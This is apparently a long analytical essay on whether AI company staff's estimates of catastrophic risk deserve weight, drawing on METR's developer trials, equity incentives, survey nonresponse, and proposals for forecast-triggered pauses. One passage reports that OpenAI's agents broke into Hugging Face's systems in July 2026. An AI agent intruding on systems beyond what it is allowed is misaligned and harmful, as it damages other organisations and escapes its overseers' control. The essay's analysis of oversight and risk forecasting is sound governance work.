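| Separate information | Experts whose errors correlate at 0.39 are worth at most 2.6 independent ones |
| Feedback | Biases in Google's internal markets shrank as traders gained experience |
| Reason to be candid | Anonymous employee reviews predicted companies' bad news better than their good news |
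| A question that can be checked | A change of format cut the public's median chance of extinction from 5 percent to 1 in 15 million |

An aggregate can be reliable even if one condition fails. For years, American households' inflation forecasts were accurate even though the households had no special knowledge of inflation. An analyst can also correct a biased panel's forecasts if she can score its past ones. If nobody can score them, she has to rely on the panel's knowledge and candour.

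### What staff know

Staff use new models before the public does and see test results that their employers never publish. Thirteen current and former employees wrote in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024), that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work.

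That helps with questions about the company's own models. But a catastrophe would also depend on rival developers, governments and criminals, and an engineer has no special knowledge of those. Many employees don't work on the models. The AI company staff who had signed a public statement by late July 2026 included a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer, according to the list copied by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*.

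*Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes Samuel Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This is one person's impression of his colleagues. If he is right, knowing more about AI may make people more worried, or senior staff may have joined early because they were already worried. They may also feel freer to say that they are worried.

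### Feedback from everyday use

Programmers who use AI tools see the results every day, which could teach them how much the tools help. METR, the non-profit that reviewed Anthropic's Risk Report, tested this in a trial reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in software projects they knew well. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a random draw then decided whether they could use AI on it. They mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

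| Source | Effect of AI on completion time | A 60-minute task would take |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% shorter | 37 minutes |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 38% shorter | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 24% shorter | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% shorter | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | 19% longer | 71 minutes |

The machine learning experts included people from leading AI companies. METR gave the experts a detailed description of the study and paid them more for accurate forecasts. All the groups still erred in the same direction, so averaging their forecasts would not have helped.

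The developers could tell long tasks from short ones. The times they forecast had a correlation of about 0.6 with the times the tasks took, both with and without AI. But they did each task only once, either with or without AI, so they never learned how long it would have taken the other way. Staff who estimate how much AI speeds up their company's research have the same problem.

Becker and colleagues warn against concluding that AI slows programmers down in general. These developers worked on large, mature projects and had an average of five years' experience with them, so there was less that AI could help with. The size of the slowdown was also uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent.

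### Newer tools and a harder experiment

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In its February 2026 update, METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, and 4 percent less for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero.

METR considers these figures very weak evidence, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, possibly also because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had left some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

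When developers keep tasks out of a trial, the result can hide much of AI's benefit. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six. AI would save her 20 percent of her time across all ten. If she keeps three of the four out of the trial, the saving on the remaining seven is only 7 percent. METR therefore thinks the real speed-up was probably larger than its estimates, and that developers in early 2026 gained more from AI than those in early 2025.

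METR's *AI usage survey*, published in May 2026, covered 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while the median reported gain in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. Respondents also recalled a 1.3-fold gain in value for March 2025, when the developers in the first trial were working more slowly with AI than without it. The trial involved different people and measured speed rather than value, so both results could be right, but it is a reason to doubt what respondents recalled.

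METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have corrected their answers because they knew about the first trial, or may have corrected too much. Their work may also differ, or they may be less able to switch to tasks where AI helps most. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. It also examined the seven respondents who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It could see public results for only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

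These results are another reason not to take Anthropic's fourfold figure literally. But the trial's gap of about 40 percentage points came from 16 people using older tools, so it would be wrong to subtract it from every such estimate. AI experts have also erred in the other direction, by underestimating future test scores. The trial shows that people can be confidently wrong about something they never get to observe, but it doesn't show whether staff overestimate or underestimate the chance of a catastrophe.

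### Reasons to understate the risk

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. According to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026), Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees held a reported $232 billion in equity. That is an average of about $44 million each. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* cites estimates that about 2,800 of them held more than $10 million, which puts the median slightly above $10 million.

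In a large anonymous survey, an employee's own answer hardly affects the value of her shares, even if she owns enough of them to have an obvious reason not to alarm investors. Suppose she has $10 million in her employer's shares, 1,000 people reply, and the share price falls by 1 percent for every five percentage points added to the mean estimate of catastrophe. If she answers 20 percent instead of 10, the mean rises by 0.01 percentage points and she loses about $200.

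Money is more likely to affect what she sincerely believes, as the link between Google employees' optimism and the company's share price suggests.

Staff can't sell most of these shares quickly. They could sell 10 percent on the first day and can sell another 35 percent after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most must set the number of shares, the price and the date of any sale in advance, and many of them must wait 60 days. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* lists releases of insiders' shares that continue after the results for the second quarter of 2027. The founders can't sell most of their stock for a year, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* (2026).

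Fixed sale dates make it hard for employees to talk up the share price and then sell right away. But they also prevent an employee who learns something worrying from selling immediately, which gives her a reason to hope the news stays private until she can sell.

An employee's share sales wouldn't reveal what she thinks about extinction, even though bank managers' houses showed what they expected of the housing market. Anyone with most of her wealth in one company has good reason to sell some of it, and the money would be no use to her if she expected everyone to die.

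Former employees have faced more direct pressure. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in equity, 85 percent of his family's wealth, by leaving OpenAI without signing an agreement not to criticise the company. AIWI also cites a claim that such agreements had bound more than 500 former employees. After the practice became public in May 2024, OpenAI said it would remove these clauses and release most former staff from them. Confidentiality agreements still limit what staff at AI companies can disclose.

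The law only partly protects them. California's SB-53 was the first US state law to protect AI whistleblowers. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, was still pending in early November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It would protect current and former staff and contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law or a company's failure to respond to a specific danger. An employee who only forecasts a 30 percent chance that AI will kill everyone has reported none of these, so the bill might not protect her.

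Staff may also doubt that an anonymous survey is anonymous. AIWI describes a report that OpenAI's security team used a special version of ChatGPT, with access to internal messages and documents, to work out who could have leaked information to the press. Although this was a leak investigation and not a survey, an employee who has read about it may well hesitate before answering her employer's questionnaire.

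Speaking out has nevertheless become easier. Of the five people who signed the 2024 letter while working at an AI developer, four stayed anonymous. By late July 2026, 867 of the 1,134 people who had signed *Pacing the Frontier* gave their names, though almost a quarter still withheld theirs. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist were among those named, so employees of these companies who signed publicly were agreeing with their own leaders, which takes little courage.

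### Reasons to overstate it

Ghaffary reports in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* a common suspicion that technology leaders predict disaster to advertise how powerful their products are, or to encourage regulation that suits them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 percent. In a filmed interview about the risks, Google DeepMind researcher Mary Phuong invites viewers to be suspicious because the company pays her, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

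Messages that journalists have seen suggest that staff do not sound calmer in private, as they presumably would if the warnings were only marketing. *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*, in The Straits Times, reports that when the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", one employee wrote in a company chat that "it's what we've all been saying". The people who talk to reporters are not typical, but the messages are evidence that some staff believe the warnings.

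Sincere people can also be biased towards high estimates. Someone who took a job to make AI safer has a reason to believe the danger is serious, because her work would matter much less if it weren't. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says he would leave if he did not believe his work reduced the risk. Others want to slow AI development and know that a high number in a survey would help. The prospect of attention may also encourage high estimates, since Coxon's posts received more than 100 million views.

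Respondents may also lean towards the known views of whoever asks. In *Existential risk from AI survey results*, Rob Bensinger raised this possibility about his own 2021 survey, because people knew his views and his employer's. The same discussion mentions that, conversely, people may give lower estimates when their names will appear beside them.

These opposing pressures do not necessarily cancel. Suppose everyone privately puts the risk at 10 percent, but some people state half that and the rest state double. If the two groups are equally large, the mean is 12.5 percent. If four in five people understate, it is 8 percent. An analyst who sees only the mean can't infer the 10 percent from it.

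### Who joins, who leaves and who replies

Anthropic had fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024, so more than four in five of its staff in September 2026 had joined since then. If the average answer changed over that period, new hires could account for all of the change.

Companies also attract different people. Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, says many at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understand them but believe nobody else will act responsibly (TechSpot, 2026). If he is right, an average for "AI company staff" depends heavily on how many respondents come from each company. Anthropic supplied 533 signatures on *Pacing the Frontier*, equal to about a tenth of its workforce, while OpenAI supplied 330 and Google 191.

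Departures can also change the average. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 employees put the risk at 50 percent and the other 900 put it at 5 percent. The mean is 9.5 percent. If half of the worried group resigns, the mean among those who remain falls to 7.4 percent, even though nobody has changed their estimate.

Axios' *AI+* (2026) reported in February that some staff had quit in protest, but it isn't always clear why people leave. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, wrote that "the world is in peril" but did not specify why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

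A survey of current staff also misses everyone who doesn't reply. Suppose 30 percent of a company's staff reply, and 60 percent of those put the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent or more. They make up 0.3 × 0.6 = 18 percent of all staff. The true share of staff who put the risk that high could be anywhere from 18 percent, if none of the other 70 percent do, to 88 percent, if all of them do.

| Share who reply | Lowest possible share of all staff | Highest possible share |
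|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 96% |
| 30% | 18% | 88% |
| 60% | 36% | 76% |
| 90% | 54% | 64% |

The range is as wide as the share of staff who did not reply, however large the company is. If 60 percent of respondents take one side, more than 83 percent of staff must reply for the survey to prove that most staff take that side.

The range narrows if we assume that people who didn't reply are at least half as likely as respondents, but no more likely, to see a risk of 10 percent or more. The true share would then lie between 39 and 60 percent. This assumption may be reasonable, but the survey provides no evidence for it.

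Response rates can be very low even when the question is about productivity. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed answered its survey. A survey that lets people skip questions, as AIWI's anonymous survey of AI company staff does, can also lose answers to individual questions. If 30 percent of staff take part but only half of them answer the question about risk, the range in the example widens to between 9 and 94 percent.

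The filmed interviews are an even less representative sample. Palisade Research, the non-profit that made them, recruited people through its own contacts, and its organisers admit that too many came from safety teams. It had published 12 of the 22 interviews it recorded when SMARTmania reported on them. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Nanda put the chance of human extinction at 10 percent or more, which he called "ridiculously high". Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50 percent.

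### How much of their information is separate

Because of trade secrets, AI developers' staff don't all have the same information. An engineer at OpenAI doesn't see Google's unpublished test results, and a company has reason to keep its most sensitive work within a few teams. Staff also use the same model for different jobs, so a security specialist and a chemist will notice different strengths and failures.

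But their opinions about AI's future draw on much the same information. Staff of several companies discuss the danger in office channels, encrypted chats and private dinners, according to The Straits Times. AI researchers also meet at parties and conferences, where the journalist Jasmine Sun has spent time, according to Qureshi's introduction to an interview with her. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gathered to discuss what to do. If their estimates rose afterwards, thousands of people were reacting to the same event.

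Anthropic's rules fix employees' share sales in advance, partly so that executives can discuss sensitive matters more openly with staff. This should make each employee better informed, but it could also make their information more alike.

Asking people at several companies helps somewhat. If errors correlated at 0.5 within a company and 0.2 between companies, thousands of answers from one company would be worth two independent forecasts, and thousands from each of four companies would be worth about 3.6. Nobody knows the real correlations for forecasts of catastrophe, because measuring them requires many known outcomes.

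### Verdicts on three kinds of question

| Condition | What a model can do now | What will happen within a year | Whether AI will cause a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant knowledge | Strong | Strong for their own company | Partial |
| Errors that do not all run one way | No, for gains in speed | Doubtful | Unknown |
| Separate information | Some | Some | Little |
| Feedback | Daily, except on comparisons with no AI | Yes, if somebody keeps score | None |
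| Reason to be candid | Fair, if anonymous | Limited by confidentiality | Strong pressures in both directions |
| A question that can be checked | Yes | Yes | Not in time to be useful |

Staff reports about what a model can do now deserve considerable weight when they describe something people have seen, such as whether the model finished a week's work without help. Outsiders with access to the model can check these reports by trying the same task, and reports from people in different jobs each add information. Estimates of how much more productive the model makes people deserve much less weight, even when they come from people who use it all day.

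**What will happen within a year.** Staff probably forecast their own company's next test results better than outsiders do, because they know about training runs and unreleased models. They may be less reliable on when their own projects will finish, since people tend to underestimate how long their work will take. Someone could soon check these forecasts against what happened, but without a public record of such scores, the staff's advantage is unproven. For now, their average is most useful when compared with outsiders' forecasts and with a simple continuation of past trends.

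The average of staff estimates should not be used as the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Staff may not even agree on what counts as one. Sun describes meeting someone who thought superintelligent AIs deserved the future more than humans do, though she doesn't believe this view is common in AI companies.

An employee with $10 million in shares who publicly puts the risk at 10 percent probably means it but, as with someone who resigns, her sincerity doesn't make her estimate accurate. Other researchers can examine her reasons more easily than her number. For example, one of the Anthropic insiders quoted by Curi and colleagues says the company doesn't yet have a plan for getting AI that is far more capable than humans to pursue the goals people intend. Other researchers can ask to see whatever plans exist and judge whether they would work.

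## How could staff estimates be collected so that they deserve weight?

Organisers could fix many weaknesses of the existing staff surveys by changing things such as the answer options, the wording and the list of people invited. But they can't give staff feedback on forecasts of catastrophe, so even a much better survey would not measure the risk itself. It could still show what staff believe, how far they disagree and how well they forecast nearer events.

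### Who runs the survey

| Organiser | Main advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Quick, and can ask about secret models | Gains from a reassuring answer and employs everyone who replies |
| A hired auditor | Can promise staff confidentiality | Depends on the company for its next contract |
| A regulator | Can require companies to take part | Staff may fear that their answers will become evidence in an investigation |
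| An independent body | Has the least to gain from the result | Needs the company's permission to ask about secret work |

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), the economist Jason Abaluck argues that AI companies have too little incentive to reduce the risk of extinction. He would let them pilot a forecasting scheme but wants a government agency or its contractor to run it.

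An independent body often has to bargain for access. In its pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR tested the companies' most capable internal models. In return, it let each company redact non-public information or withdraw silently partway through. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions.

Letting companies withdraw silently would be much more damaging in a staff survey. A company whose staff gave alarming answers could leave, and the public would see only the results from companies whose staff were less alarmed. An independent body therefore seems the best choice to run the survey, provided that each company publicly commits to taking part before anyone answers.

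### Whom to ask

If only 30 percent of staff answer an open invitation, the share who think the risk is above a given level could lie anywhere in a range 70 points wide. If the organiser instead draws 300 names at random and follows up until 240 reply, the missing answers leave a range of 20 points, and sampling error adds about six points on each side.

Response rates depend heavily on how people are approached. For its survey of AI use, METR (2026) got a far higher response rate from its staff and their contacts than from the other people it emailed. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, asked 92 selected experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about good safety practice, and 51 replied. Payment may also help. METR paid most of its respondents, an average of $200 each, and at that rate 300 people would cost $60,000. Employees with millions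 in shares may care more about their time than the money. METR recommends a shorter questionnaire because many of its respondents complained of fatigue.

The organiser should sample researchers, engineers, managers and other staff separately, to get enough answers from each group. For questions about productivity, METR suggests asking managers or productivity researchers, who are closer to decisions about what AI tools are worth. Larger samples are practical too. Anthropic's survey about Opus 4.6 had only 16 respondents, but a later workplace chat poll about Mythos Preview got 130 answers.

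### Checking employment without names

AIWI tries to confirm that anonymous respondents work at AI companies by recruiting through channels it trusts, asking trivial questions that only an insider could answer, and removing contradictory responses. These checks would stop a casual impostor but probably not a recent former employee. AIWI also stores contact details separately from answers and tells people not to reply from a work device. It promises "no metadata collection", but says on the same page that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. It may mean that it collects only metadata that can't identify anyone, but staff who worry about leak investigations will want it to say so explicitly.

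A stricter method keeps employees' names and answers in separate organisations. The outside body creates one-time codes, and the company hands them to the sampled employees at random without recording who gets which. Employees then send their answers to the outside body under these codes instead of their names, and the company never sees the answers.

If respondents keep the same codes, the outside body can score their forecasts over several years, as the Philadelphia Fed does with its numbered panelists. But this weakens anonymity, because a long series of answers is easier to trace to one person than a single answer.

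### The question and the scale

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, according to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. He called the risk from current models low, but he worries about superintelligence that emerges once AI systems can improve themselves. If a survey asked him only how risky AI is, he could honestly answer high or low.

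Abaluck wants each forecast specified as tightly as a prediction market contract. The organiser would have to fix the condition, the event and its severity, the deadline, the place and AI's role. In his example, the condition is that OpenAI releases GPT-7 before June 2028 without enhanced biological safeguards. The event is an AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least a million people anywhere by June 2029, with access to GPT-7 as a substantial cause. People could still disagree about what caused an incident, but respondents would at least be estimating the same thing. Such a narrow question leaves out every other kind of catastrophe, so the organiser would need to ask several questions.

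METR recommends that Anthropic add an option such as "very unlikely", defined as a chance below 1 percent, or let people enter any percentage. Free entry is much better for catastrophe estimates, because a single option for everything below 1 percent would record 1 in 200 and 1 in 2 million as the same answer. If someone types 0.001 percent, the survey should then show "1 in 100,000" and let them correct it, since the public's answers changed so much between percentages and "1 in X" odds. Few people can tell 1 in 100,000 from 1 in a million, so the geometric mean of odds is a risky way to pool such answers.

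METR also recommends neutral wording. An organiser who isn't sure which wording is neutral can give two versions to random halves of the sample and publish both results, though each version then gets only half the respondents. METR also wants companies to report what access respondents had to the model and for how long.

### Answering alone, then discussing

Staff should write down their own estimates before seeing anyone else's, because agreement among people who have seen each other's answers is much weaker evidence. It is less clear whether they should then discuss the question and give a second estimate.

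One option is the Delphi method, which the panel on 24 kinds of AI risk used. The group's forecast is the average of the answers in the last round, as Rowe and Wright (2001) explain in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*. Their earlier review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a plain combination of separate answers in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one, also with two ties.

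If Delphi were no better than plain averaging, it would win at least 12 of 14 decided comparisons less than 1 percent of the time. But the count doesn't show how large the gains were, and studies that find no gain are less likely to be published. The review also found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured methods.

*Delphi Critique* objects that the Delphi method often produces "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus", and that experts' answers usually can't be distinguished from laymen's. OTexts' *The Delphi method* points out that because the panelists never meet, they also depend heavily on the facilitator to pass on the important information. A facilitator employed by the company could decide which worries the other panelists read.

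The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) allows more open discussion. Hemming, in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*, sets out the steps:

1. The organiser recruits a diverse group.
2. Each member studies the question alone and gives a private estimate.
3. The organiser combines the estimates and shows members how theirs compare.
4. A facilitator leads a discussion.
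5. Each member gives a second anonymous estimate, and the organiser combines these.

*Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues, 2017) tested the IDEA protocol on geopolitical events and reports that it performed well. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes a test in which 76 people, randomly divided into eight groups, remotely forecast 14 events on the Great Barrier Reef. The organisers could compare their answers with what happened. A similar design would suit an AI company. Separate groups reduce the influence of any one persuasive colleague, and the spread between groups shows how much the result depends on who is in each group.

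In discussions inside a company, a junior engineer may not want to contradict her manager, so the organiser could have people write under pseudonyms or group them by rank. The groups also can't easily include people from rival companies, who may not share secrets. Specialists still disagree about the best way to collect and combine judgments, as Hanea, Burgman and colleagues acknowledge, so the organiser should keep both the private first answers and the ones given after discussion.

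### Scoring staff on nearer events

The same questionnaire should include questions whose answers will be known within a year. Abaluck suggests asking about release dates, unreleased models' test results, security incidents short of disaster, and signs that an AI system can copy itself without help. He would use these questions to test AI programs with inside access, but they would work equally well for staff.

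Suppose a panel gives a 10 percent chance to each of 20 independent events, and six of them happen. It expected two. If every probability was right, the chance of six or more is

1 − Σ C(20, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 0 to 5,

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k events out of 20. The result is about 1.1 percent, so the panel's probabilities were almost certainly too low. Its Brier score is (6 × 0.81 + 14 × 0.01) ÷ 20 = 0.25, no better than saying 50 percent every time. The outcomes also favour a forecast of 30 percent over one of 10 percent by about 22 to 1.

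This calculation assumes that the events are independent. If they came in ten pairs, and the two events in each pair either both happened or both didn't, the chance of six or more happening would be 7 percent, which is much weaker evidence against the panel. Twenty questions about one model's test scores might amount to only two or three independent ones.

The organiser should ask the same questions of outsiders who have only public information. If staff do no better than the outsiders on their own company's next model, their inside knowledge isn't helping their forecasts. Answers about a company's plans can reveal secrets, though, and some staff can influence the outcome they are forecasting.

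For quantities without a public record, METR wants to ask the same people again. Its respondents expected AI to make their work 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027, and METR could compare that forecast with what they report then. This would check whether people's answers are consistent over time, though both figures could be too high.

### How far the record carries over

Suppose staff put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2035 at 2 percent, because they give some dangerous capability a 20 percent chance of arriving and disaster a 10 percent chance if it does. If they have underestimated how fast capabilities arrive when forecasting nearer events, an analyst might raise the 20 percent to 40, which doubles their estimate of catastrophe to 4 percent. But she has no similar record of forecasts to use in correcting the 10 percent, which could easily be several times too high or too low.

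Forecasts of smaller harms, such as security incidents, are closer to the question of interest, but they don't show whether defences that stop small incidents would stop a large one. Short-run accuracy also didn't help to choose between high and low estimates in the existential-risk tournament.

Staff who can't forecast their own company's next model give others little reason to trust their forecasts for the next decade, so even a poor record is useful. A good record is a reason to listen to their arguments about catastrophe, but it doesn't show that their estimate of its probability is accurate.

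### What to publish

The organiser should publish the whole distribution of answers, because a single average hides most of what the survey found, and should also report how many people were invited and how many answered each question. Publishing the results by role as well would show whether senior staff are more worried than junior staff, as one Anthropic team leader believes.

Results for small groups can reveal individuals' answers. Suppose five people on a team give a mean estimate of 12 percent. One leaves, and the other four repeat their answers, which average 5 percent. Anyone who sees both means can work out that the person who left said 5 × 12 − 4 × 5 = 40 percent. The organiser should therefore combine small groups when reporting results, even though this hides some differences between roles.

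First and final answers should appear side by side, with the reason for each change. The rules for questioning or removing an answer should treat high and low estimates alike. One model is METR's survey of AI use, in which METR gave each response points for contradictions, such as reporting more experience with AI agents than with AI tools in general, and removed the 10 of 359 responses with the most points. METR checked that most of its main results didn't depend on where it set the cutoff.

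A company that is alone in publishing a high estimate may lose customers to a rival that publishes nothing. Companies could reduce that risk by releasing their results on the same day, although competition law may limit what they can agree to.

### Proposals for acting on forecasts

METR's recommendations would make company surveys more informative without tying any decision to the answers. METR also suggests tracking other signs that AI progress is speeding up, such as how efficiently companies turn computing power into better models and how much they spend on research.

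Abaluck goes much further, proposing that a public body build several forecasting programs on leading AI models and give them read-only access to every major developer's code, training runs and research notes. The programs would estimate the chance of specific disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if current plans went ahead. If the chance passed a set level, the regulator would pause development until the forecast risk of resuming had fallen for a fixed period.

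Regulators could then act before a model has shown a dangerous ability, and could update the forecasts far more often than they could run a survey. The programs would first have to perform well against human forecasters. In Abaluck's own comparison, the best models forecast about as well as the median member of the public and worse than superforecasters. But his human forecasts all date from July 2024, so he had to link two periods statistically to compare them with newer models. Until the models catch up, he would add less frequent forecasts by superforecasters.

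He doesn't specify what level of risk should trigger a pause, except to say that a risk of extinction above 10 percent within a year would demand immediate action. He mentions taking the highest risk as one way to combine several. That would cause many false alarms. If random error gives each of ten forecasts a 5 percent chance of wrongly passing the limit, and the errors are independent, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will pass it.

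Because Abaluck's forecasts are conditional, like those in the mask mandate example, a regulator also can't use them to determine which remedy would work. Abaluck accepts this and argues that they would at least show that some action is needed.

He also suggests that companies run internal prediction markets and give staff money they must trade with, so that each market is active enough. Such markets could work for release dates and test results, but not for extinction.

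### When answers become votes

If a survey's result can stop a release, employees may give whatever number favors the decision they want. Suppose a company will halt a release if the mean estimate of catastrophe reaches 10 percent. Of its 100 respondents, 90 believe the probability is 5 percent and ten believe it is 30 percent, so the honest mean is 7.5 percent. If the ten say 60 percent instead, the mean rises to 10.5 percent and the company halts the release. Employees who want the release can lower the mean by answering zero.

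A larger sample can make dishonest answers more likely. *Information Aggregation in Polls* (Morgan and Stocken, 2008) models a policymaker who polls people with different information and aims. In a small poll, honesty can be in everyone's interest as long as the others are honest too. In a large one it isn't, and people with extreme views may misreport while moderates stay truthful. For example, an employee who wants slightly more caution than her managers do could push the decision much further than she wants by answering falsely in a poll of five. In a poll of 500, a false answer moves the decision only a little, in the direction she prefers. METR's advice to survey more people therefore works better when the survey informs a decision than when it determines one. The gain from a false answer in a large poll is tiny, though, and for many people a reward for accuracy or a dislike of lying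 would outweigh it.

Making the survey advisory might not stop staff from slanting their estimates to sway decisions. All members of the committee that sets US interest rates submit inflation forecasts, but only some vote at any time. Tillmann (2011), in *Strategic forecasting on the FOMC*, found that non-voters who wanted tighter policy forecast more inflation than the consensus, and those who wanted looser policy forecast less. He concludes that they used their forecasts to influence the discussion.

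Part of that pattern could be sincere, since people who expect high inflation have good reason to want higher interest rates. Schultefrankenfeld (2017), in *Appropriate Monetary Policy and Forecast Disagreement at the FOMC*, found that members who voted for higher rates than the majority also forecast higher inflation. Tillmann's case is stronger because he found a systematic difference between voters and non-voters. Staff who answer an advisory survey are like the non-voters, so removing the formal trigger probably won't make them fully candid.

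Another remedy is to give an outside panel the same evidence as staff. METR's review of Anthropic's Risk Report came fairly close. Anthropic shared examples of the model's mistakes, the survey questions, an internal review of the report and some results of its internal monitoring. METR could therefore point out gaps in the company's argument, which an average of staff answers could not have revealed. But the work took from 6 March to 27 April, when the model was already public. Outsiders can also have reasons to slant their answers, such as wanting to keep their access.

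Comparing the two groups' estimates is more useful than relying on either group alone. If staff say 20 percent and outsiders say 5, the staff may know something the outsiders don't, or they may be trying to stop the release. The organiser can show the outsiders the staff's written reasons and ask again. If the outsiders' estimate rises to 15 percent, the staff probably had information or arguments that the outsiders lacked. If it stays at 5, the gap could come from a difference in judgment or from staff answering tactically, and the organiser can't tell which from the numbers alone.

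A company could also measure the tactical part directly by dividing respondents at random into two halves, telling everyone which half they are in, and using only one half's answers in the release decision. With 150 people in each half and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a gap of about five points between the means would be hard to explain by chance. The test would miss tactical answers that cancel out, and people in the unused half might still hope to influence the decision if they expect managers to see their results.

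Staff estimates are therefore better used to start an outside review than to stop a release. An employee who exaggerates could delay a release by some weeks, but to stop it she would still have to persuade reviewers who can examine the evidence. For the review to take place before the release, the company has to give the reviewers access while the model is still being tested.
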